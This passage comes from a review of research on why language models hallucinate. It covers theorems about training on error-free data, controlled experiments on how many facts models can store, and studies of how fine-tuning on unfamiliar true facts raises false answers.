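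The result holds for any architecture and any amount of true data, but it shows only that there is some set of correct answers that the models would fail to reproduce. The proof constructs those answers to differ from the models' outputs, and nothing in it suggests that the answers to questions about birthdays or chemistry follow that pattern. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that is the correct output. Kalai and colleagues can describe a program that never hallucinates, while Xu and colleagues prove that none exists, because they count abstentions differently.

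### Enough true data can make errors rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) respond to Xu and colleagues by asking how often the errors would occur. They allow each input to have several acceptable outputs. They assume that the training inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions the model will later face, and that each comes with an acceptable output. They assume nothing else about the truth, which need not be computable.

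The guarantee lets a developer choose any two small probabilities, say 1% and 5%. Given enough examples, a particular training method then produces a model that hallucinates on fewer than 1% of new questions, with at most a 5% chance that an unlucky training sample prevents this. The number of examples needed depends on which questions people ask. The developer can calculate a sufficient number in advance if they know a limit on how common long questions are.

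The training method memorizes every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. It succeeds because, with enough data, almost every question anyone asks is already stored. The amount of data needed is enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible inputs of 20 characters, and the number grows exponentially with length. Suzuki and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method needs exponentially many examples, unless it exploits some regularity in language or in the facts.

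Data that meet this condition are error-free and very nearly complete for the questions people ask. Suzuki and colleagues remark that completeness can make up for some errors. Their argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. A few pages with the wrong birthday for Ellery would then do no harm, as long as more pages had the right one.

The guarantee is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose that people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but those make up only about one in a million of the questions people ask. Suzuki and colleagues compare this with data compression, where engineers accept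 errors whose probability they can make as small as they like, but the researchers acknowledge that what is acceptable depends on the use.

Suzuki and colleagues' result is also compatible with the singleton bound. As a sample from a fixed distribution grows, the missing mass shrinks towards zero, and the bound shrinks with it. Suzuki and colleagues misread the 2024 theorem as applying when the training data and the real world follow different distributions, but Kalai and Vempala draw both from the same distribution. The results differ because Suzuki and colleagues let the data grow until almost nothing is missing, while Kalai and Vempala consider the data a developer has.

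### True text may not show which model to choose

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) studies a learner that has to pick its model from a fixed set. A developer is in this position after choosing a network design, because training can only adjust the network's parameters. One of the paper's examples has two candidate models and two lists of 100 statements, which share one statement. Every statement on the first list is true, but only the shared statement on the second list is. Each candidate outputs statements at random from its own list. The training text is the shared statement, repeated. It is entirely true, but it doesn't show which list is the true one, and a learner that picks the wrong candidate gets a model whose output is 99% false.

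The main theorem uses a varied text to avoid the objection that such a repetitive one carries no information. Half of the text's statements come from a very large range in which everything is true. The other half come from a second very large range in which only scattered statements are true, although there are far more of these than the square of the number of training examples. With so many statements to draw from, the text probably contains no repeats, and without repeats it looks the same whichever range is the wholly true one. Whatever method the learner uses, there is a case in which it picks the wrong model more than a third of the time. That model's output is entirely false, even though the other candidate's would be almost entirely true.

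Wu and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the bound. A learner that may produce any model, instead of choosing from a fixed set, can repeat its training examples at random, which avoids falsehoods but produces nothing new. The more useful way is to give the learner a limited family of rules, one of which the true statements are known to follow. The learner can then rule out the rules that conflict with the training text and write only statements that are true under all the remaining ones. With enough examples, this makes hallucinations as rare as the developer likes while keeping the model as informative as the source of its training text. The method requires no labelled falsehoods, but Wu and colleagues give no efficient way to carry it out.

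The family of rules must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements that its rules can label true or false in every possible combination. For rules of the form "every number below some cutoff is valid", the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule can accept 7 and reject 3. The number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. For independent birthdays, the VC dimension is at least the number of people. Prior knowledge of this kind therefore helps with facts that follow rules but does little for the facts behind the singleton bound.

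### What labelled falsehoods add

In one hypothetical case, an endless numbered list of plausible statements is either entirely true or contains exactly one falsehood. The training text presents true statements from the list in random order. If statement 5,000 has not appeared so far, the learner cannot tell from any finite number of true examples whether it is false or has just not come up yet.

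Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, assume that the true statements form one of a countable collection of possible sets, and that the training text is a random sample in which every true statement has some chance of appearing. They prove that a model that writes one token at a time cannot, as the data grow, become able to write every true statement it has not yet seen and nothing false, unless the collection is "identifiable in the limit". This means that some method can eventually settle on the right set from true examples alone. Most interesting collections, including the numbered list, are not identifiable in this sense. Later proofs extend the result to other kinds of model.

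A model can avoid falsehoods by giving up breadth, the ability to produce all the true statements. For the numbered list, it could write only statements whose number is higher than the count of examples it has read. Eventually that cutoff passes the false statement, and from then on the model makes no errors, but it leaves out lower-numbered true statements that it hasn't yet read. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already proved that some cautious method like this exists for every countable collection.

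A model fails this standard if it has any chance, however small, of writing a false statement, so the theorem gives no error rate to compare with the singleton rate. The theorem also covers only fabrications, because Kalavasis and colleagues do not count errors copied from the training data as hallucinations.

They also prove that both goals become achievable, for every countable collection, if the training data include false statements labelled as false. This works for the numbered list because a model can assume that everything on it is true until it reads that statement 5,000 is false, and then leave that statement out.

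*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) shows that labels make the same difference to detecting hallucinations. The paper's detector has to decide whether everything a model might write is true. It reads true statements one at a time and can check whether the model might write a given statement. The paper proves that a detector can eventually decide correctly if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit. If the model can write the whole numbered list, for example, the detector would have to determine whether one statement is false, which it can never do from true examples. With labelled examples of both true and false statements, detection becomes possible for every countable collection.

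Both papers present these results as support for using human feedback in post-training. That support is limited because the proofs assume that every possible statement will eventually appear with a label, whereas human raters see very few. A single label may also provide little information, since learning that Ellery was not born on 19 October leaves 364 possible dates. Labels are much more informative when one falsehood provides evidence about others, as an error in arithmetic can.

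Error-free training data can include falsehoods that are labelled as false. For example, "Some websites wrongly say that Ellery was born on 19 October" is a true sentence. A curator who marks the wrong date as wrong, instead of deleting every mention of it, keeps that information available to the model. Karbasi and colleagues and Kalavasis and colleagues show that such information can be valuable in principle, but their theorems do not establish whether a language model trained on such sentences would learn to reject the false date.

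### Which perfect data each theorem concerns

These theorems all assume error-free training data, but they differ in how much of the truth the data cover. None compares a model trained on flawed text with one trained on a corrected version, so they don't show what share of a model's falsehoods correcting the data would remove.

| Theorem | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala, extended by OpenAI | Error-free but incomplete; the extension allows abstentions that do not match what the model lacks | For arbitrary facts, a calibrated model errs at roughly the singleton rate or more |
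| Xu and colleagues | Error-free, in any finite amount | For any model, some set of correct answers makes it wrong on infinitely many inputs |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Error-free and nearly complete for the questions people ask | Errors can become as rare as the developer likes |
| Wu and colleagues | Error-free, in any finite amount | A learner limited to a fixed set of models may pick one whose output is all false, even when a nearly error-free one is available |
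| Kalavasis and colleagues | Error-free and, in the limit, complete | A model cannot in general avoid every falsehood and still cover every truth, unless the data also label falsehoods |
| Karbasi and colleagues | Error-free and, in the limit, complete | A detector cannot in general tell whether a model hallucinates, unless the data also label falsehoods |

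## Models trained from scratch on nothing but true facts

To find out how often a real network makes false statements after training only on true text, researchers have to know everything in its training data. That is close to impossible for a chatbot, but researchers who build the corpus themselves can tell whether an error comes from a missing fact, a forgotten one or a false statement in the corpus. They include no false statements, so the model has none to copy, and they list every fact they include, so they can test the model separately on facts that were in the corpus and facts that weren't.

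### Millions of facts from a knowledge graph

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) used a Google database in which each entry has a subject, a predicate and an object. An entry might read "Ruth Ellery, date of birth, 9 October 1931". The researchers trained their models only on entries like this, with a marker before each part. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a predicate and had it generate the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if the database didn't list that object for that pair. The database may contain mistakes, but they don't affect the results, because any answer that matches the database counts as correct.

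The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The smallest training set, about 1% of the graph, contained 6.5 million entries, and the researchers trained some models on it for 200 passes. They also trained models on 10% of the graph, for up to 20 passes, and on all of it, for one or two. They kept every fact about certain subjects out of the training data, so that a model couldn't infer a hidden age from a date of birth it had been trained on.

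At a sampling temperature of 1, the largest model still gave wrong answers on roughly 5% of the facts it had read, even after 200 passes over the 1% set. At a temperature of 0, which removes the randomness, the rate fell to about 1.5%. Most of the errors at temperature 1 therefore came from random sampling, on facts the model answered correctly at temperature 0.

Every model was wrong at least half the time on the subjects the researchers had held back. The error rate would have been close to 100% if every fact had been as hard to guess as a birthday or the names of an album's tracks, but some were easier. A person's name, for example, may suggest a nationality. The models also had no way to decline to answer, since every entry in their training data ended with an object.

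Models needed 20 or more passes over the training facts to get close to their lowest error rate on them, but with long training their error rate on the held-back subjects eventually rose. To get errors on the training facts down to 5%, Hron and colleagues needed a model about ten times the size that a widely used 2022 rule recommends for that amount of text. Many developers train models smaller than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

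In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, an employer and three other attributes. At first the model learned only how common each value was, and it predicted the same spread of values for everyone. The length of this stage grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the corpus. When the model began to learn facts about individuals, it simultaneously began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never read about.

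For people who weren't in the training text, a calibrated model would have kept its probabilities in line with the general distribution of answers. Training did not push this model to do so, because none of the text was about those people. Its guesses about them would almost always be wrong either way, but misplaced confidence makes the guesses harder to distinguish from facts it learned. The model was at least less confident about these people than about those in its training text.

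### Why more facts led to more errors

Language models usually improve when they are trained on more text. But in the knowledge-graph experiment, models of the same size, trained for the same number of passes, did worse on their training facts when the training set was ten times larger. Hron and colleagues explain that ordinary text repeats facts and phrases, so one page can help a model predict another. The knowledge-graph entries hardly overlapped, so each additional entry was one more thing to memorize. For example, learning the tracks on one album doesn't help a model predict the tracks on the next.

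A theorem in *The Cost of Compression*, by Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), describes this effect for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose there are N possible questions with K equally likely answers each. A learner reads the answers to M of them and has B bits of memory, where one bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question. Its error rate over all the questions is then at least

(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K).

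The first part is the error from storing too many facts in too little memory. In it, δ(r) is the lowest error rate that any storage method can achieve with r bits per fact. It is zero when r is at least log₂K, which is 8.5 bits for a birthday, and it rises as r falls below that. The second part is the familiar error from guessing about facts the learner never read.

Take a population of 4 million people and a memory of 8.5 million bits, just enough for a million birthdays.

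| Birthdays read | Lowest possible error on those birthdays | Lowest possible error on all 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% | 74.8% |
| 2 million | 38.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 million | 64.0% | 64.0% |

As the learner reads more, it becomes less reliable about what it has read but more accurate about the population as a whole. It gets about 1.4 million birthdays right in the last row, compared with 1 million from its own reading in the first. A higher error rate on training facts therefore does not prove that the additional data did harm. Wang and colleagues add that a learner free to choose could keep some facts reliable by memorising them and ignoring the rest.

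The researchers looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, an existing open model, by teaching it random facts through a small set of added parameters. Its errors on those facts rose as they taught it more facts, and a larger set of added parameters delayed the rise.

### Fewer errors or more answers

Lowering the temperature reduced errors in the knowledge-graph models, but it also made them miss more of the right answers. Many questions, such as who wrote a paper, have several right answers in the graph. Hron and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question and measured precision, the share of those answers that were right, and recall, the share of the right answers listed in the graph that came up at least once. If a paper has four authors and a model names the same one 16 times, its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. Lower temperatures raised precision but lowered recall, and the researchers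 point out that a model can easily hallucinate less by making fewer claims.

The researchers also trained detectors to catch the remaining errors, using copies of each model adjusted to flag its wrong answers. High accuracy was weak evidence that the detectors for the best models worked, because a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time if the model errs on only 5% of questions. By a measure that corrects for this, the errors of larger models were harder to detect, though there were fewer of them. A model would have to recognise the same errors to say "I don't know" in the right places.

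### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge fit into a model. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters on biographies of as many as 20 million invented people, and used each model's loss to calculate how much it had learned about them. With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for networks of different shapes and for several designs, including LLaMA's and Mistral's.

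Each person in the biographies has one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers, all chosen at random. The base-2 logarithm of the product of these numbers is 47.6, so recording one person's details takes 47.6 bits. If the corpus describes a million people, recording which of the 160 million possible names are in use adds about 7.3 bits per person. The million biographies then contain about 55 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter, a model needs some 27 million parameters to store them.

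By the same measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

Models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. After 1,000 exposures, models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter recalled the biographies almost perfectly. Errors on facts in the training data are therefore avoidable, at least in a small artificial world, if the model has enough capacity and enough exposures to each fact.

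The largest knowledge-graph model probably had enough capacity to store all 6.5 million entries. At 2 bits per parameter, its 1.6 billion parameters would have given it nearly 500 bits per entry, far more than a date or a name requires. The smallest model had about one bit per entry, so it could not have learned most of them however long it trained.

Varied wording also affects whether a model can use what it has stored. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single biography with fixed wording, models stored almost as many bits as before. But in their earlier work, models trained on such text could recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them, even after fine-tuning on similar questions about other people. Training on a true fact may therefore do little to prevent false answers if the fact always appears in the same words.

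Later measurements have mostly fallen between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. The 2025 paper *How much do language models memorize?* reports about 3.6 for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. That figure includes everything a model retains about its particular training set, not only the facts it can recall.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts without mistakes, and let it read each fact up to 40,000 times. They found that the width of the network, meaning the length of the lists of numbers it computes with, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. When they counted every parameter, capacity levelled off at between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per parameter. Width alone makes the model look far more efficient because it leaves out the table in which the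 model stores one list of numbers for every person or thing. For their largest set, of 49,920 facts, this table made up 99% of the parameters.

Estimates of the model size needed to memorise a real collection of facts depend heavily on the amount of training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 paper, cites a calculation that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise the public database Wikidata in 100 passes. Basareh and colleagues think the experiments behind that calculation stopped too early and so underestimated how much a model can memorise.

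### Text that competes for the same space

Real corpora mix the facts a user cares about with a great deal of other text. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by making seven-eighths of the training text "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people so that the model was unlikely to read about any one of them twice. After reading each useful fact 100 times, the model had stored about a twentieth of what it stored without the junk.

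The table applies their results to the million biographies above, on the assumption that the measured ratios hold for a corpus of that size.

| Training text | Readings of each useful fact | Bits stored per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 1,000 | 2 | 27 million |
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 1 | 55 million |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 | 1.1 billion |
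| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 0.33 | 165 million |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.77 | 71 million |
| Seven-eighths junk, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 0.5 | 110 million |
| Seven-eighths highly repetitive text | 100 | 1 | 55 million |

The marker was a special token at the start of every useful biography. On the web, a site name such as "wikipedia.org" could serve the same purpose. The model learned to prioritize the text after the token without any instruction about what the token meant. Repetitive text that described the same thousand people over and over did no harm.

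The junk biographies were as accurate as the useful ones, and the damage came from their number and variety. Deleting such text may well reduce a model's false answers, but that reduction doesn't count towards the removable share, because the deleted text was true. Correcting a false sentence leaves the model with about as much text to learn. Correction saves room mainly where a corpus contains several versions of one fact, because it turns them into repetitions of a single version.

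In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with real web pages instead of junk and with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The effect was more abrupt. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but about 80% of their contents at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had similar thresholds.

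More training didn't solve the problem. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters had learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies after training on each about 3,000 times. The model had enough capacity to store them. If these biographies hold about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, they contain some 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could store 140 million.

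Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, with the model's limited capacity going wherever it lowers the average loss most. Storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Learning general patterns from web pages also lowers it, but by less and less as the model grows. A fact that makes up too small a share of the training data is therefore not stored, however many times it appears in total. Web pages have plenty of patterns to learn, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's random junk, which may be why 1,000 exposures to a fact were nearly enough when the rest of the data was junk, but 3,000 were useless when it was web pages.

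The argument implies that a model of a given size can learn only facts that appear above a minimum frequency. In the experiments, this threshold was roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, another 2026 paper, likewise argues that structured knowledge crowds out random facts. It estimates that the memory left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters would suggest.

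Two changes to the training data helped models learn more facts without correcting any errors. The first was to remove some of the true facts. At a mixing ratio where the 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing, Gu and colleagues kept a random half of the biographies and showed the model each one twice as often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy to 40%, but keeping 62.5% put each person's frequency back below the threshold for learning, and accuracy collapsed. The second change, tested with real Wikipedia biographies, was to add short summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation. This multiplied the number of facts learned by up to 20.

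### Changing how many facts appear only once

The theorem linking hallucination to the singleton rate predicts that a calibrated model will produce more falsehoods when more of its training facts appear only once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by varying how often facts were repeated while keeping the number of training examples the same. They gave each fact a random number of copies, drawn from a distribution in which a few facts get many copies and most get few, and then sampled the training examples from those copies. Adjusting the distribution's shape let them set the singleton rate almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

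The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

A bigram model makes its errors by joining parts of different true records. It might write correctly that Amy Adams and Jeremy Renner starred in *Arrival*, directed by Denis Villeneuve, and then give the year as 2021. It predicts the year only from the preceding item, the genre, and Villeneuve's *Dune*, another science fiction film, came out in 2021. The resulting record is false even though each adjacent pair of items in it occurs in some true record.

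Miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, so hallucination rates below the singleton rate are consistent with the theorem. But Miao and Kearns found no fixed formula linking the three quantities, because the numbers varied with the type of model and the data. Their design also can't isolate the effect of missing facts. With the number of examples fixed, a lower singleton rate generally means fewer facts to learn, each repeated more often, which would help a model remember them.

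They then fine-tuned four existing language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less and learned faster when the singleton rate was lower. These models had already been trained on ordinary text, so the researchers controlled only the last stage of training.

Next, Miao and Kearns deliberately made the models overconfident. They took a corpus with a singleton rate of about 28% and, for the last third of training, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. In the smaller T5 model, hallucination fell by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same after the repetition began, while that of a model trained without the repetition kept slowly improving.

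The two results are compatible because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text the models wrote unprompted, where no question set the subject. Suppose that 30 of every 100 statements a model writes are false. After the repetition, 40 of every 100 are about the repeated people and are all true, while the error rate in the other 60 is unchanged. The model then writes 18 false statements instead of 30, a cut of 40%, but it is no more accurate when someone asks about one of the other people. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that a model may keep generating the repeated facts, and they advise developers to check which examples they repeat.

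The benefit was much smaller in the GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, and doing both had little or no effect. Miao and Kearns still see their results as a reason to question the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. Removing duplicates raises the singleton rate, but it also helps prevent models from reciting their training text instead of learning general patterns. The experiments didn't test how repetition affects a model's reasoning.

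### From lists of facts to ordinary text

The error rates from these experiments don't carry over to ordinary models. Each entry in the knowledge graph appeared once per pass, while in a web corpus a famous fact may appear a million times and an obscure one once. The researchers also tested all facts equally, but real users ask about some more than others. Hron and colleagues expect repetition to make models trained on ordinary text more reliable than theirs, and note that their models were much smaller than the best ones of the time.

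Real facts also help predict one another, while most of the artificial ones were designed not to. Basareh and colleagues built one list of facts in which every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does, and another in which some facts followed from two others, as you can identify someone's grandmother from their mother and her mother. Even this little structure let models learn both lists with a narrower network than random facts required.

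Some evidence suggests that the frequency threshold exists outside the laboratory. Gu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on 14,000 questions about subjects with Wikipedia articles. For each model, they looked for the number of page views above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Larger models generally reached that accuracy for less popular subjects. But page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. The models were also trained on ordinary web pages, so some of their wrong answers may have come from false statements on those pages.

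Artificial corpora can't settle how often that happens. Because they contain no false statements, the share of errors that correcting the text could remove is zero by design. Like the theorems, they don't show how many more errors the same model would have made if trained on flawed text. None of these models was trained on text that gave Ellery's birthday as 9 October in one place and 19 October in another.

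## How training on new true facts can cause false answers

Most of the models trained from scratch on clean facts learned everything in one stage. Developers train a chatbot in several stages, and the sample answers they use for fine-tuning often contain facts the base model never learned. Even if all those answers are true, learning them can make the model answer other questions wrongly, including ones it used to get right.

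### Sorting facts by what a model already knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took questions based on Wikidata and asked the base model each one ten times, preceded by different worked examples. Each time, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They sorted the questions into four categories and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each category.

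| Category | The base model's answers | Share of questions | Test accuracy, best stopping point | Test accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only some random draws right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

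The test questions did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Its accuracy fell most after fifty passes over unknown facts. On highly known test questions, it was 95.6% at the best stopping point but 55.8% at the end.

In their main experiments, Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown facts while keeping the number of examples fixed. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. At the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the training set made almost no difference. With longer training it learned those too, and its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

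accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples).

If half of the examples are unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, though by less, with a last coefficient of 3.0 instead of 8.3. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

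Every fine-tuning example was true, so these errors are not among those that accurate data would remove. Correcting a false example may not prevent this kind of harm either, because the model may be just as unfamiliar with the true version.

### Learning to answer without knowing

One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. When an example states an unfamiliar fact, the model can't recall the answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like.

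In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to splitting its probability evenly between B and C, a blind guess it had learned from the unfamiliar training questions.

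This explains false answers about things the model never knew, but it is less clear why a model would guess when it knows the answer. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) suggests that the model learns to rely on the type of question and ignore the name in it. For example, it might answer "actor" when asked for someone's occupation because that is a common occupation. The paper proves that a simplified network gives the wrong answer once the weight on the name falls below d/S, where d is a constant and S measures how strongly the network has stored the fact. This threshold is higher for weakly stored facts, so they fail first as the weight falls.

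Training on true facts can cause false answers even when the facts aren't new to the model. Ghosal and colleagues trained a small model until it could complete every fact in its original form, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about either the most common or the rarest subjects. Fine-tuning on the common subjects gave about 10% better results on other questions than fine-tuning on the rare ones. With Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on the better-known half of three real question sets beat fine-tuning on the other half by 4–7%.

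### New facts that disturb old ones

The other explanation is that storing a new fact changes parameters that already hold old ones. Zucchet and colleagues, who found that confident errors about unseen people appear together with factual recall, also trained their small model on 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

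Zucchet and colleagues link this collapse to the model's misplaced confidence. Training first has to undo wrong guesses about the new people, and stored facts deteriorate in the process. Fine-tuning on people the model had already read about, but only rarely, caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. Stopping early protected PaLM 2-S but would not have helped here, because the damage came at the start. The small model had learned only biographies, so its early collapse may not be typical of models trained on ordinary text.

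In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the explanations directly. They first repeated the 2024 experiment on newer models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached 93% accuracy on other well-known facts, then dropped to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

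They then taught the model which countries invented places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points after it learned a million realistic names, and by at most 4 after it learned a million identifiers. With 10,000 new places, making the realistic names more like identifiers reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and then 2.1.

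Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by

change in score = η × a × ρ.

Here η is the learning rate, a depends on the answers involved, and ρ is the overlap between the network's representations of the new and old subjects. Bergadena's representation overlaps with Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece.

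A shortage of storage space does not explain these results, since it should reduce accuracy on old facts whatever the new places are called. The results are weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing, because a model might learn to guess only about names that resemble those in its new examples, and a random identifier does not resemble "Milan".

Models can also repeat new material in unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on short texts, one at a time. After learning a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model said that polluted water could be vermilion. This happened often when the model had given the text's key word a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training, and rarely otherwise. The texts ranged from true statements to falsehoods and scrambled words, so the experiment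 shows the effect of surprising text, not specifically of true text.

### A controlled test with 3,000 invented people

When researchers use real facts, they have to infer from a model's answers what it already knows. Dang, Hu and colleagues avoided this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (November 2025) by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B further pretraining on biographies of 2,000 of them. Half of those 2,000 became the known set for fine-tuning, and the other half became the test set. The remaining 1,000 people, whose biographies were left out of this further pretraining, formed the unknown set.

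The baseline model learned to answer questions about all four attributes of known people. In each of four other versions, the questions about one attribute were about unknown people instead. The researchers also tested every version on 1,000 real questions from Wikidata, and the baseline scored 19.9%.

| Attribute taught with unknown people | Accuracy on that attribute, baseline | Accuracy on that attribute, after unknown facts | Accuracy on real questions |
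|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half on average, while accuracy on the other three never fell by more than about 3 percentage points. Some of the large drop may have occurred because replacing the known people also removed the examples that taught the model to recall that attribute. The drop on real questions is harder to explain this way.

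The researchers also varied how many of the facts about one attribute were unknown. When they kept the known facts, accuracy declined slowly at first and then sharply once unknown facts dominated. Severe errors appeared with even a small number of unknown facts when the known ones were removed, leaving no other examples of that attribute.

The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. After training on reasoning problems about unknown people, accuracy fell by 16.6% on problems with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on problems with the same meaning but different wording.

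The effect also occurs in further pretraining. When Dang and colleagues put the questions there instead of in fine-tuning, it was mild in a short run but severe in longer ones. With ten times as much data, training on unknown birth years reduced accuracy on birth years from 81.7% to 13.0%.

### Where the damage occurs in the network

Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the part of a network that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. They measured attention to a person's name as the model began its answer. Training on unknown facts reduced this attention, and larger reductions were associated with more errors, as Ghosal and colleagues had predicted.

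To test whether the link was causal, they penalized changes to the attention layers' outputs during fine-tuning. Errors fell substantially on the affected attribute and on the real questions. But on the real questions, attention to names fell further than it had without the penalty. Attention to names therefore can't fully explain the errors, and the penalty may have helped by keeping the network closer to its earlier state in other ways.

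Zucchet and colleagues instead blame changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Attention in their model remained stable while its performance collapsed, and they reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention. Kaplan and colleagues found that updating only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as updating the whole network. Updating only attention caused little forgetting, but the model also learned almost none of the new facts. The two accounts may be compatible, since changing the feed-forward layers also changes what later attention layers receive.

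### Familiar facts and abstention as remedies

Mixing familiar facts into the training data does not reliably prevent the effect. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, half of the examples were familiar, and accuracy still fell by 15 points. Zucchet and colleagues mixed the original biographies back in, which helped the model recover but did not stop the initial collapse.

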